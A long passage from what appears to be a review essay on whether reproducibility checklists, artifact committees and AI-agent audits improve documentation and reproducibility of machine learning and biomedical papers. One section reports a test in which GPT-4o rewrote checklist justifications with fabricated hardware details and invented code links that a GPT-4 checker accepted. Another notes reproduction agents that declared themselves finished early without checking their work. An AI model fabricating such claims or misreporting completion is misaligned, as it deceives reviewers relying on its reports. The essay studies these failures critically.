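Five of the seven slopes steepened, but this is weak evidence, because seven coin tosses give five or more heads about 23% of the time. The size of the change in hardware reporting is much stronger evidence. A slope of 11.74 means that the share of papers describing their hardware rose by nearly 60 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, after rising by about 3 points in the previous four years.

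The checklist is a plausible cause. NeurIPS introduced a code policy and a reproduction challenge in the same year, but a code policy gives authors little reason to list their graphics processors. The growing expense of training models seems a weaker explanation, because ICLR publishes much the same kind of research and its hardware slope was only 2.17 after 2022, when it introduced an optional statement that doesn't cover hardware. At ICML, whose guidelines do cover hardware, the slope rose from 1.56 to 7.35.

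The results for AAAI and IJCAI are harder to explain. Their checklists also cover hardware, yet their slopes rose only to 1.92 and 1.23, so a question on a form evidently isn't enough by itself. Researchers who submit to them may have taken the form less seriously, or may more often do research in which the hardware hardly matters.

The NeurIPS figure could also reflect errors in how the model coded the papers. NeurIPS publishes completed checklists with its papers, and Coakley and colleagues don't mention removing them from the text, so the model might have mistaken a checklist answer about computing resources for a description of the hardware. The validation sample suggests that this was rare. About a third of the full set came from NeurIPS, and the error rates imply that the model wrongly credited only 3 of the 160 papers in the sample with a hardware description, although the human readers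 could have made the same mistake.

The slope for code hardly changed, even though NeurIPS had a checklist question and a policy on it. Releasing code takes far more work than writing a sentence about hardware, and authors were already releasing more code every year. The NeurIPS results suggest that a checklist can get authors to add information they already have, but they don't show that it gets authors to do additional work.

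### Weaknesses of the comparison

Open datasets were already so common that growth in their use had to slow. Their use rose by 3.48 percentage points a year between 2014 and 2018, and at that rate it would have gone from 68% in 2014 to over 100% by 2024. The slope fell at AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS, and the analysis counts all three as cases in which the checklist brought no improvement. The comparison with coin tosses assumes that half of the slopes would have steepened without checklists, which is too high a share for an item near its ceiling.

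A checklist could also produce a sudden jump and leave the slope unchanged. Researchers who study policy changes often use an interrupted time series, which can separate the two effects:

$$y_t = a + bt + cD_t + dD_t(t - t_0)$$

Here $y_t$ is the documentation rate in year $t$, $t_0$ is the first year with the checklist, and $D_t$ is 0 before that year and 1 from then on. The jump is $c$ and the change in slope is $d$. Coakley and colleagues tested only whether $d$ was positive. Suppose 40% of papers describe their hardware in every year before the checklist and 60% in every year from $t_0$ on. Then $c$ is 20 points and $d$ is zero, so their test would find no effect despite the 20-point increase. When a conference makes a form compulsory on a particular date, a jump is at least as likely as a gradual change.

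Code release may have jumped in this way. Across all five conferences, it rose by 56 points between 2014 and 2024. The fitted line for 2014–2018 accounts for about 17 of those points and the line for 2019–2024 for about 29, which leaves roughly 10 for the single year between 2018 and 2019, twice the usual yearly rise. This calculation is rough because the first and last years may lie off the fitted lines. Even if the jump was real, the new code policies at NeurIPS and ICML are a more likely cause than the checklist.

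ICML has only two years of data after the checklist, so its slope for that period is just the difference between those two years. If about half of papers report an item, chance variation in which papers ICML accepts can easily move that difference by 1.5 points, and four of ICML's seven slopes changed by less than 1 point. If ICML was already using a version of the NeurIPS checklist in 2020, some of the years counted as "before" also belong in the period after the checklist.

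The count of 15 also gives every slope equal weight, so the change in hardware reporting at NeurIPS (almost 11 points a year) counts as much as the change in open datasets at ICML (about a quarter of a point). The 35 comparisons aren't independent either, because each set of papers was used for seven of them.

Authors whose paper NeurIPS rejects often submit it to ICLR or ICML, and they probably keep the hardware description. The NeurIPS checklist could therefore have improved papers at other conferences in years that the study treats as free of checklists, which would make the later checklists look less effective. Checklists could also look more effective than they are if teams that dislike documentation avoid conferences with strict forms, because the papers at those conferences would look better without anyone changing their habits. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't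 control for this.

The most serious problem is that all five conferences had a checklist or at least a guideline by 2023, so nobody can tell how documentation would have developed without one. The nearest substitute for a comparison group is the items that a conference's own form left out. Of the 26 slopes for items on the forms, 12 steepened (46%), compared with 3 of the 9 for items left out (33%). The average slope fell by only 0.1 points a year for items on the forms, but by 2.1 points a year for the others. This is consistent with checklists sustaining improvements that were otherwise fading. But nine slopes are very few, five of them come from ICLR, and some items may have gone out of fashion. Pseudocode, for instance, may seem less necessary when the code is available.

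For most of the conferences, then, the slopes are weak evidence for or against an effect of checklists. They rule out a large, general acceleration after checklists, but not jumps or smaller effects on particular items.

### Why the comparison in language processing looks more favorable

Magnusson and colleagues found a possible rise in reporting in natural language processing, which seems like the opposite result. Part of the difference arises because they relied on authors' own answers for the later years.

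The two studies also measured different changes. Magnusson and colleagues compared reporting in 2018 with reporting in 2020 and 2021, and did not subtract any existing trend. At the five machine learning conferences, code release was growing by 4 or 5 points a year without checklists. If reporting in language processing was growing at a similar rate, most items would have been 8 to 15 points higher by 2020 or 2021 anyway. Both studies found that later papers report more, including about computing resources, and they differ mainly in whether they attribute the increase to checklists.

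### Committees that run the code

Some computer security conferences go further than a checklist and have an artifact evaluation committee, whose volunteers try to run the code of accepted papers and award badges if it works. Authors choose whether to take part. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 machine learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Two people assessed each paper, looking for code in the paper, on the authors' websites and through search engines.

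They found code for 298 papers, or 40%. To judge the committees, they compared the yearly share of papers with code before 2020 and from 2020 on. They then shuffled the data 10,000 times and found that chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one 6.8% of the time ($p = 0.068$), so they reported no significant difference.

This is weak evidence that committees don't work. Only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had a committee in those years, and it supplied 232 of the 744 papers. If its committee had raised code sharing by 20 percentage points, the combined figure would have risen by only about 6. The test may also have been unable to produce a significant result. Olszewski and colleagues set the significance threshold at about $p = 0.005$. If they shuffled ten yearly figures, as their description suggests, there are only 120 ways to choose the three later years,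 so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

Even a significant result would have been weak evidence, because code sharing was rising anyway and the test doesn't account for that. The three conferences without a committee could have served as a comparison group, but the test combined them with USENIX Security.

Olszewski and colleagues tested whether committees improved the availability of code, but not whether they improved its functionality. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* nevertheless cites their study as showing that committees improved neither. Olszewski and colleagues did notice that code submitted to the USENIX committee ran more often than other code, but they had too few cases for a statistical test. The difference may also arise because authors with working code are more likely to submit it.

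The same group used a better design in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025). They collected 2,009 papers from ACSAC and WiSec, which both introduced committees in 2017, and from two similar conferences without committees. Across all four, the share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023. Over the whole period, 40% of the code from ACSAC and 20% of the code from WiSec ran, compared with 29% and 36% at the two conferences without committees.

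At ACSAC, code that had been through the committee was somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than code that hadn't. At WiSec there was no clear difference. The researchers point to how the committees work as an explanation. ACSAC's evaluators and authors exchange messages for a month, and authors can fix what fails, whereas WiSec's committee tries the code and announces the result. This explanation is plausible, but ACSAC is also larger and may have more people to do the work.

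### A checklist with a comparison group

The best-controlled before-and-after study comes from biology. In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring life-science authors to complete a checklist when revising their papers. NeurIPS later modelled its own checklist on this one. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 443 papers published in Nature journals before and after the change with 436 papers on similar topics from other publishers. A colleague removed dates, author names and journal names so that the assessors would not know which group a paper belonged to. Two people assessed each paper, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

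The main measure was whether a paper on animal experiments addressed all four of the following:

- whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random
- whether they were "blinded", meaning that they didn't know which animals had received the treatment
- how they chose the number of animals
- whether they excluded any animals from the analysis

In the Nature journals, the number of papers that addressed all four rose from 0 of 203 before the checklist to 31 of 189 (16.4%) after. In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. A general trend towards better reporting can't explain that difference, because it would have appeared in the other journals too.

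The result is still far below the researchers' 80% target, but requiring all four items at once is a harsh standard. After the change, 68% of the Nature papers addressed random assignment and 63% addressed blinding, compared with 12% and 5% in the other journals.

Authors could satisfy the checklist by stating that they had not taken a precaution, and most who satisfied it did so this way. The share of Nature papers that reported blinding rose from 4% to 23%. Among the remaining papers, the share that at least mentioned blinding rose from under 2% to 55%. Knowing that an experiment wasn't blinded helps readers, but it doesn't improve the experiment. As with hardware at NeurIPS, reporting improved most on items that authors could satisfy with one sentence.

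The study found no improvement in code sharing, the item closest to machine learning practice. Before the change, authors supplied code with 3 of the 14 papers that used their own programs, compared with 5 of 24 after it, but these numbers are too small to show much.

The 198 comparison journals were a mixed group, many of them less selective than Nature's journals. The researchers therefore caution that their results don't show an improvement relative to similar journals. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (2017) compared *Nature* papers with papers from a more similar journal, *Cell*, in 2013 and 2015. Reporting of the animals' sex improved over time when both journals were combined, but the change wasn't significant in either journal alone, so the checklist is unlikely to be the only cause.

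Changing the instructions to authors seems to achieve less than making them fill in a form. The American Physiological Society updated the instructions for its *Journal of Neurophysiology* in 2016 and 2018, after an audit publicized poor statistical reporting there. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* describes a second audit, of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020. Several practices were the same or worse, and 40% of the papers still didn't define a threshold for statistical significance.

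Nature's editors could follow up on the form during revision and ask authors for missing information. The editors and reviewers probably also paid more attention to reporting in general after May 2013. A comparison between journals can't separate the effect of that attention from the effect of the form.

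## Evidence from trials of checklists

Comparisons of papers from before and after checklists were introduced are hard to interpret because reporting was already improving and conferences changed several things at once. A randomised trial avoids both problems. If a conference chose at random which submissions had to include a checklist, the two groups would, on average, be alike in everything else, including how careful the authors were and what kind of research they did. If more of the papers with checklists then had error bars, and the difference was too large to be due to chance, the checklist must have caused it.

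A large conference has enough papers for a randomized trial of a checklist. If NeurIPS had randomly split its 6,743 submissions of 2019 in half, and half of all papers reported a given item, the reporting rates of the two groups would typically have differed by about 1.2 percentage points by chance. A checklist that changed the rate by 4 points would probably have had a detectable effect.

Searches found no randomised trial of a reproducibility checklist at a machine learning conference. The first use of the NeurIPS checklist, which Pineau and colleagues call a "trial", was a pilot without a comparison group. Conferences have run randomised trials of other parts of peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes how ICLR randomly divided its submissions into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews received automatic feedback. *Use and Effects of LLMs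 in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models.

The closest randomised evidence on checklists comes from biomedical journals, many of which ask authors for similar forms.

### A form that nobody checked

The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist improves their papers. The trial, known as IICARus, covered 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015.

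For 845 randomly chosen manuscripts, the journal told authors that they had to complete the checklist, giving the page on which each item appeared, before review could continue. It handled the other 844 manuscripts as usual. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the study. If authors ignored a second request, the journal let review continue anyway. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

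*PLOS ONE* accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other. The researchers removed the checklists from the files so that assessors couldn't tell which group a paper belonged to. Two trained assessors scored each paper on the 38 parts of the guidelines, and a third settled disagreements. The main outcome was the share of papers that satisfied every part, and no paper in either group did. The median paper satisfied 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other, a difference of about one part.

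Only one of the 38 parts, the details of how the animals were kept (such as temperature, lighting and food), improved significantly. The table also shows the four items that the study of Nature journals used as its main measure.

| Item | No checklist request | Checklist request |
|---|---|---|
| How the animals were kept | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether assignment to groups was random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
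| Sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Excluded animals | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Blinded assessment of results | 18.8% | 19.2% |

The increase in reporting of random assignment is also large. Chance would produce a difference that big in only about one in a thousand trials, although the researchers hadn't planned to analyse this item separately. Authors can report random assignment or living conditions in a sentence, like the hardware descriptions that became so common at NeurIPS. But blinding also takes only a sentence to report, and few more authors reported it.

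Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist without compliance checks has little or no impact, though "little" is more accurate than "no". Of the 38 reporting rates, 29 were higher in the checklist group, 6 were lower and 3 were the same. Excluding the one statistically significant item, the average rise was about 2 percentage points. The rates all come from the same papers, so they aren't independent evidence, but they are consistent with a small general improvement that the trial was too small to confirm. The researchers had designed it to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, and they argued that only a large effect would justify the extra work for authors. Requesting the checklist also added about three days to the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

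The IICARus paper attributes the result mainly to the fact that nobody verified the forms. It contrasts this with the Nature journals, where editors were heavily involved and reporting improved much more. It also suggests that submission is probably too late to ask, and that a shorter list would probably work better. The trial couldn't test any of these explanations because it had no group in which anyone checked the forms.

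### Asking authors and checking their papers

A small trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* did include such a group. The journal already required clinical trial manuscripts to come with a completed checklist based on CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for such trials. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, took 24 manuscripts submitted with a checklist and randomly chose 12 for an extra check. A researcher used the submitted checklist to look up eight core items in each manuscript and wrote specific requests, which the editor sent to the authors with the reviews.

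Before review, the 24 manuscripts adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight items, even though all of their authors had completed the form. After revision, the average was 7.0 for the checked manuscripts and 5.7 for the others. After adjustment for the groups' different starting scores, checking added 1.43 items, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 0.31 to 2.58. Six manuscripts were rejected and never revised, so the researchers estimated scores for them. Among the 18 revised manuscripts, the difference was 1.75 items.

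This comparison is the most relevant to conferences that already have a checklist, because both groups filled in the form but only one group's forms were checked. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, because there were only 24 manuscripts and one person checking.

An older trial was larger but less conclusive. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned 92 papers at *Medicina Clínica*, a journal in Barcelona that didn't ask authors to follow reporting guidelines. For 51 of them, a senior statistician wrote an additional review listing items from the relevant guideline that the paper lacked. Three junior statisticians rated the quality of each paper from 1 to 5 before and after revision.

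Quality improved in 43% of the papers with the additional review and in 20% of the others. The main measure, the average rating, rose by 0.25 points more with the additional review, but the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) includes zero, so the review may have had no effect. Raters correctly guessed which group a paper was in 62% of the time, so they may have favoured the papers with additional reviews. The control group had no form to complete, so the trial doesn't show whether checking papers works better than just asking for a completed form.

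Reminding reviewers to check seems to achieve much less than assigning one person to do the checking. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to look for each one. In the first, 243 published reports of clinical trials included an average of 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they did not. In the second, which covered 178 published plans for clinical trials, the averages were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

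In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues had already tested suggesting guidelines to reviewers at *Medicina Clínica*, and the team later reported that this brought no benefit. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined that trial with the 2011 trial and found no clear effect of checklists in peer review. That average isn't very informative, because it mixes suggesting guidelines to reviewers with having a statistician do the check.

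NeurIPS gives reviewers the authors' checklist answers, which is more like the reminders than the check at *BMJ Open*. Reviewers can compare the answers with the paper, but they have many other tasks.

### A language model that checked the answers

The researcher at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. A language model works much faster. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which Alexander Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a checklist assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

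The researchers recruited volunteers through a post on the NeurIPS blog eight days before the abstract deadline. The registration survey drew 539 responses, and authors later made 234 submissions of 184 different papers. For each of the fifteen checklist questions, GPT-4 received the paper and the author's answer and justification. It returned written comments, usually with four to six separate points, and rated the answer as fine or needing improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

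Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. Some of the comments may have been useful, but ratings this harsh do little to distinguish well-documented papers from poorly documented ones.

Sixty-three authors answered a survey after using the assistant. About 70% found it useful, and about 70% planned to change their paper or their checklist answers. The share with a positive view of its usefulness had been 20 percentage points higher before they tried it. Respondents had been no more optimistic at registration than non-respondents, but satisfied users may still have been more likely to reply.

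The revisions that authors described were mostly to the checklist. In 35 survey responses, authors listed specific changes they would make. Fourteen said they would write better justifications for their answers, and six said they would add details about experiments, datasets or computing resources. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, and for 39 of these they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from "No" to "Yes", which could mean that they added error bars to the paper. Goldberg and colleagues compared only the two versions of the checklist, so it is unknown how much the papers improved, if at all.

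The assistant also raised false alarms. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. Authors often said that the assistant had asked for something already in the paper. In one case it mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the setup. It read only the text, so it could miss information in figures or a linked code repository. These complaints don't give an error rate, because that would require experts to judge a sample of the ratings.

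The researchers then tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions, with three attempts at each and no changes to the papers. Ratings improved on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained fabrications, such as hardware that the paper never mentioned or an invented web address for the code. The assistant accepted these justifications, although it was supposed to compare the authors' answers with the paper.

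This matters little for authors who want honest advice, since they gain nothing by deceiving the assistant, but it would matter a great deal if a conference used the ratings to accept or reject papers. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but authors could also use newer models to write their justifications.

The experiment had no control group, and the volunteer authors who revised their checklists might have done so before the deadline anyway. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the changes to the assistant and call for randomised experiments. They could have given access to a random half of the people who registered and compared the two groups' final papers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) used a similar design for general feedback on 31,020 preprints. Its researchers emailed AI-generated comments on about half of the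 preprints to their authors and sent the other authors nothing.

### Does better documentation help people run the code?

The journal trials measured what papers report, but better reporting is useful for reproducibility only if it helps other people repeat the work. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, studied whether it does in computational social science, which uses programs to analyse data such as social media posts. For each of ten common methods, they took one version from a public site (GitHub or Hugging Face) with its original documentation, and another from their own platform, where they had documented it according to a checklist. In a later phase, they also offered the checklist versions in an online environment with the necessary software already installed.

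In 47 sessions, a participant tried to run one version of one method, and could search the web or ask a chatbot for help:

| Version | Sessions | Successful | Errors per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 18 | 72.2% | 3.6 |
| Checklist documentation | 19 | 84.2% | 2.9 |
| Checklist documentation and preset environment | 10 | 90.0% | 0.8 |

The success rates rose in the expected order, but the differences were not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a difference like the one between 72% and 84% would have required about 180 sessions with each version. The preset environment significantly reduced errors that came from the repository, such as missing files and broken dependencies, but better documentation alone did not.

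The checklist documentation may have helped participants interpret their output. With it, 63% said they could compare their output with a reference, against 22% with the original documentation. But only 20% said so in the preset environment, which also used the checklist documentation, so much of the variation may come from which methods participants happened to receive.

Momeni and colleagues say their study wasn't a randomised controlled trial. They assigned people to repositories at random, but the repositories differed in more than their documentation. They also confirmed beforehand that all the versions ran, which excluded the broken code people often find in practice. "Successful" meant that the method ran and produced output, and nobody checked whether the output matched a published result.

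The researchers wrote the checklist documentation themselves, so their study tested what guidelines achieve when experts follow them, whereas IICARus tested whether a request gets authors to follow them. A conference checklist works only if authors follow it and doing so has the intended effect.

### How far the biomedical results carry over

The finding that an unverified form changes little probably applies to machine learning too. Hair and colleagues explain that authors have little reason to revise a paper when they know nobody will compare it with the form, and this reasoning is not specific to animal research.

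The size of the effect could be quite different in machine learning, mainly because of timing. Authors at *PLOS ONE* received the request after they had finished their experiments and submitted the paper, whereas machine learning researchers see much the same form every year and can plan for it. The trial therefore can't measure what authors would do if they had expected the form from the start. Blanco and colleagues mention two earlier trials that suggest timing matters. In one, a tool that helped authors while they were writing led to a moderate improvement. In the other, a similar tool for the revision stage had no effect.

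Late requests may also achieve more in machine learning than in animal research. A biologist who didn't blind the assessors may have to repeat the experiment with new animals. A machine learning team can often retrain a small model with five more random seeds before the final version is due, although this is impractical for a model that took months to train.

In machine learning too, checking compliance should work better than only asking for it, and the advantage may be larger where code can be run. The researcher at *BMJ Open* could confirm that a manuscript described how patients were assigned to groups, but not that the assignment happened that way. Someone with a machine learning paper's code and data can sometimes regenerate the table of results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an AI agent's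 attempt to do this for 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference, using the authors' checklists as a guide to what the code should produce. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for corrections or explanations, and authors dealt with all of them. This audit also had no control group, but the agent did inspect different code when the researchers gave it blank checklists.

Even checking by hand is feasible. NeurIPS accepted about 1,420 papers in 2019. At 87 minutes per paper, checking eight items in each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

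A conference could also test this while keeping the checklist for every paper, as *BMJ Open* did. It could randomly choose half of the accepted papers for a check before the final version is due. Readers who didn't know which papers had been checked could then look for missing items and try to run the code.

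## Evidence from attempts to reproduce published papers

Researchers can test most directly whether checklist items make papers easier to reproduce by trying to reproduce published papers and noting what helped and what was missing. Until recently, this took a person days or weeks per paper, so the studies were few and mostly small. In 2026, people used AI agents (language models that can install software, write code and run experiments on their own) to try to reproduce thousands of papers. There are now far more attempts to learn from, but when one fails, it is often unclear whether the paper or the agent caused the failure.

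### Rebuilding methods without the authors' code

The best-known manual study is Edward Raff's, from 2019. Raff reimplemented the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and reproduced 162 of the papers (63.5%). A paper counted as reproduced if more than 75% of the experiments supported its conclusion. All the papers were published before any major conference had a checklist.

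In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff explains the decision to ignore released code. A paper is supposed to pass on what its authors learned, and if nobody can get the result without their code, the paper may have left out something important. The code may also contain a bug that improves the results, and rerunning it would repeat the error.

Raff also recorded features of each paper and looked for those associated with successful reproduction. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were reproduced more often, which is encouraging because both the NeurIPS and the language-processing checklists cover them. Papers that Raff found easy to read were also reproduced more often, while those with many equations per page were reproduced less often. Detailed pseudocode, which the AAAI and IJCAI forms cover, was no more associated with success than having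 no pseudocode. There was also no clear difference between papers with and without released code, but Raff didn't use that code in the attempts. Raff alone attempted the reproductions and rated the papers' readability, so a frustrating attempt could have lowered a paper's rating.

### What released code and data add

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, used the original code wherever they could find it. They took 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They didn't contact the original authors, because they thought the documentation should contain everything necessary. This made the task harder: they note that Raff's success rate had risen to 84% after contact with the authors. Those authors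 presumably supplied details missing from their papers, which a good checklist would have prompted them to include.

Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six papers fully and five partly. They had at least partial success with 6 of the 7 papers that came with code and data (86%), and with 5 of the 15 that came with data only (33%). If code made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The count of 6 is slightly uncertain because the study's detailed table lists one of those papers as a failure, even though none of the experiments completed for it contradicted the original. Counting it as a failure would give 5 of 7.

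Data documentation mattered in this sample. In five cases the dataset that the researchers found online didn't match the paper's description, and in four the paper didn't say how the data was split for training, validation and testing. All of these reproductions failed. Data splits are a standard checklist item, so this result gives checklists some support. Missing hyperparameters mattered less, with about two failures in six cases, and all four papers with unspecified random seeds were still reproducible.

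Gundersen and colleagues also concluded that the quality of code documentation doesn't matter as long as the code is available. Their sample provides little evidence for this. Only one of the seven papers with code failed to reproduce, so almost any flaw in the code would have looked harmless.

A newer study has a larger sample and less patient investigators. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper they chose one number in advance, from the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim, and decided how close the agent had to get. They also set a computing budget. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released:

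- 34 papers came with code, data and trained weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Here the agent only had to run things.
- 33 came with code and data but no weights, so the agent had to train the model.
- 33 came without code, so the agent had to write the method from the description.

The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of the first group, 27% of the second and 15% of the third. The strongest agent overall reproduced 41% of the first group and 12% of the third, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the difference between its results on the first two groups could plausibly be due to chance. A separate language model graded the attempts from the logs and outputs, ignoring the agents' own reports of success. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

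These agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with the paper. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most agents gave up or declared themselves finished long before the budget ran out. Their most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing their own implementation of the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the best current systems would probably do better.

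Human researchers can also fail to reproduce a paper even when they have its code. Gundersen and colleagues mention that Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with only a quarter of them.

| Study | Who tried | With the authors' code and data | Without the authors' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | One researcher | – | 162 of 255 |
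| Gundersen and colleagues | Researchers, up to 40 hours per paper | 6 of 7 | 5 of 15 |
| Arvan, Pina and Parde | Researchers | 2 of 8 | – |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Best of four AI agents in each group | 14 of 34 (weights released), 9 of 33 (no weights) | 5 of 33 |

Access to the original code helped in every study that compared attempts with and without it. However, differences between studies in effort, choice of papers and definition of success affected the results more than code did. For example, Raff was more successful without any code than the agents were with code and all the other materials.

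### A field-wide estimate based on 22 papers

Coakley and colleagues took the success rates of Gundersen and colleagues as the basis for their estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%, and it is easy to retrace the calculation. In 2014, 11% of empirical papers had both code and open data, and another 57% had open data only. In 2024 the shares were 64% and 27%. Applying the success rates of 86% and 33%, and counting all other papers as failures, gives

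$$0.11 \times 0.86 + 0.57 \times 0.33 \approx 0.28 \quad \text{for 2014,}$$

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64 \quad \text{for 2024.}$$

Most of the 2024 figure therefore depends on seven papers. If one more of them had failed, the estimate would be 55%. The 95% confidence interval for 6 successes out of 7 is about 42% to almost 100%, and putting these limits into the formula gives estimates from 36% to 73%.

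The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. If code made no difference and half of the papers with open data were reproducible (the overall rate among the 22), the estimate would still rise, from 34% to 46%, because more papers now use open data.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 64% figure. It includes papers that researchers could reproduce only in part. The seven papers were among the most cited of their years, so other people had probably used and debugged their code. The documentation rates count any link to code, while the earlier study located the code and tried to run it.

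*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, used an automated system to inspect 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. Code had been released for 87 of them, but the system found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and mismatches between the paper and the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial, so the system is fairly reliable about the problems it reports. Incomplete code doesn't always prevent reproduction, though. In an older study, five papers came with code for the method but not for the experiments, and only one of those reproductions failed.

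Salunkhe and colleagues also report how common each kind of release was in a larger sample from NeurIPS 2025. On papers with that mix of releases, their strongest agent would reproduce about 30%, less than half of what the 2024 estimate suggests. This comparison is rough. The agent's own mistakes account for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

### Volunteers and their agents at ICML 2026

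Conferences have long recruited volunteers to reproduce papers. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event that began at ICLR 2018, is now an official NeurIPS track, with 16 accepted papers in 2026 (ML Reproducibility Challenge, 2026). NeurIPS requires the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* to accept each paper first, and doesn't include the papers in its own proceedings. The track gives researchers some credit for work that otherwise gets little recognition. But participants choose which papers to examine, and 16 reports a year are too few to estimate how often results fail to reproduce.

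A much larger effort, the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, ran for 19 days in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Participants published a "logbook" for each paper, with the commands, outputs and results for each main claim, and a language model judged every claim. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face told agents to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released nothing, and to label small-scale tests as "toy" results.

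*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abubakar Abid, reported in August that 1,221 participants had produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and all the claims in 266 (12%). In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because the authors hadn't released what the agents needed or the agents had tested the claim only on a small scale.

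The 12% depends partly on which papers people picked and how hard they tried, so it is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are reproducible. The scoring rewarded volume, since Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for every claim that a participant fully reproduced or fully falsified and one point for a toy result. According to a pseudonymous reply to ProCreations, the participant in second place, that entry had 352 logbooks, which is more than 18 a day. Nobody can think hard about 18 papers a day, although a person could still have checked the most surprising results. The organisers verified the work of prize winners, and a falsification earned as many points as a confirmation, so the scoring gave nobody a reason to agree with the authors.

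For 242 papers, independent participants reached conflicting results. The same reply to ProCreations, written by one unnamed person and best read with some caution, compared the verdicts claim by claim. Other participants' agents had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified. In one case, a paper stated a mathematical result for a range of values, and ProCreations found that it was false at the end of the range. Another participant tested four values inside the range, dismissed a miss near the end as slow convergence, and confirmed the result. The judge accepted both findings because it had assessed each logbook on its own evidence. The test at the end of the range was the better one, but someone has to read both logbooks and understand the claim to see that.

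Some of the falsifications were correct. Abid describes a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code optimised something other than what its theory described, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that programs add to make texts equally long. Several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers. Other falsifications were themselves wrong, so the claims needed checking. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, and Dong and colleagues mention one that the organisers withdrew after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

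### Failed reproductions and false results

A failure to reproduce a published result is evidence that the result is false only after one has ruled out more ordinary explanations, such as a missing file, a mistake by the person or agent attempting the reproduction, or a different random seed.

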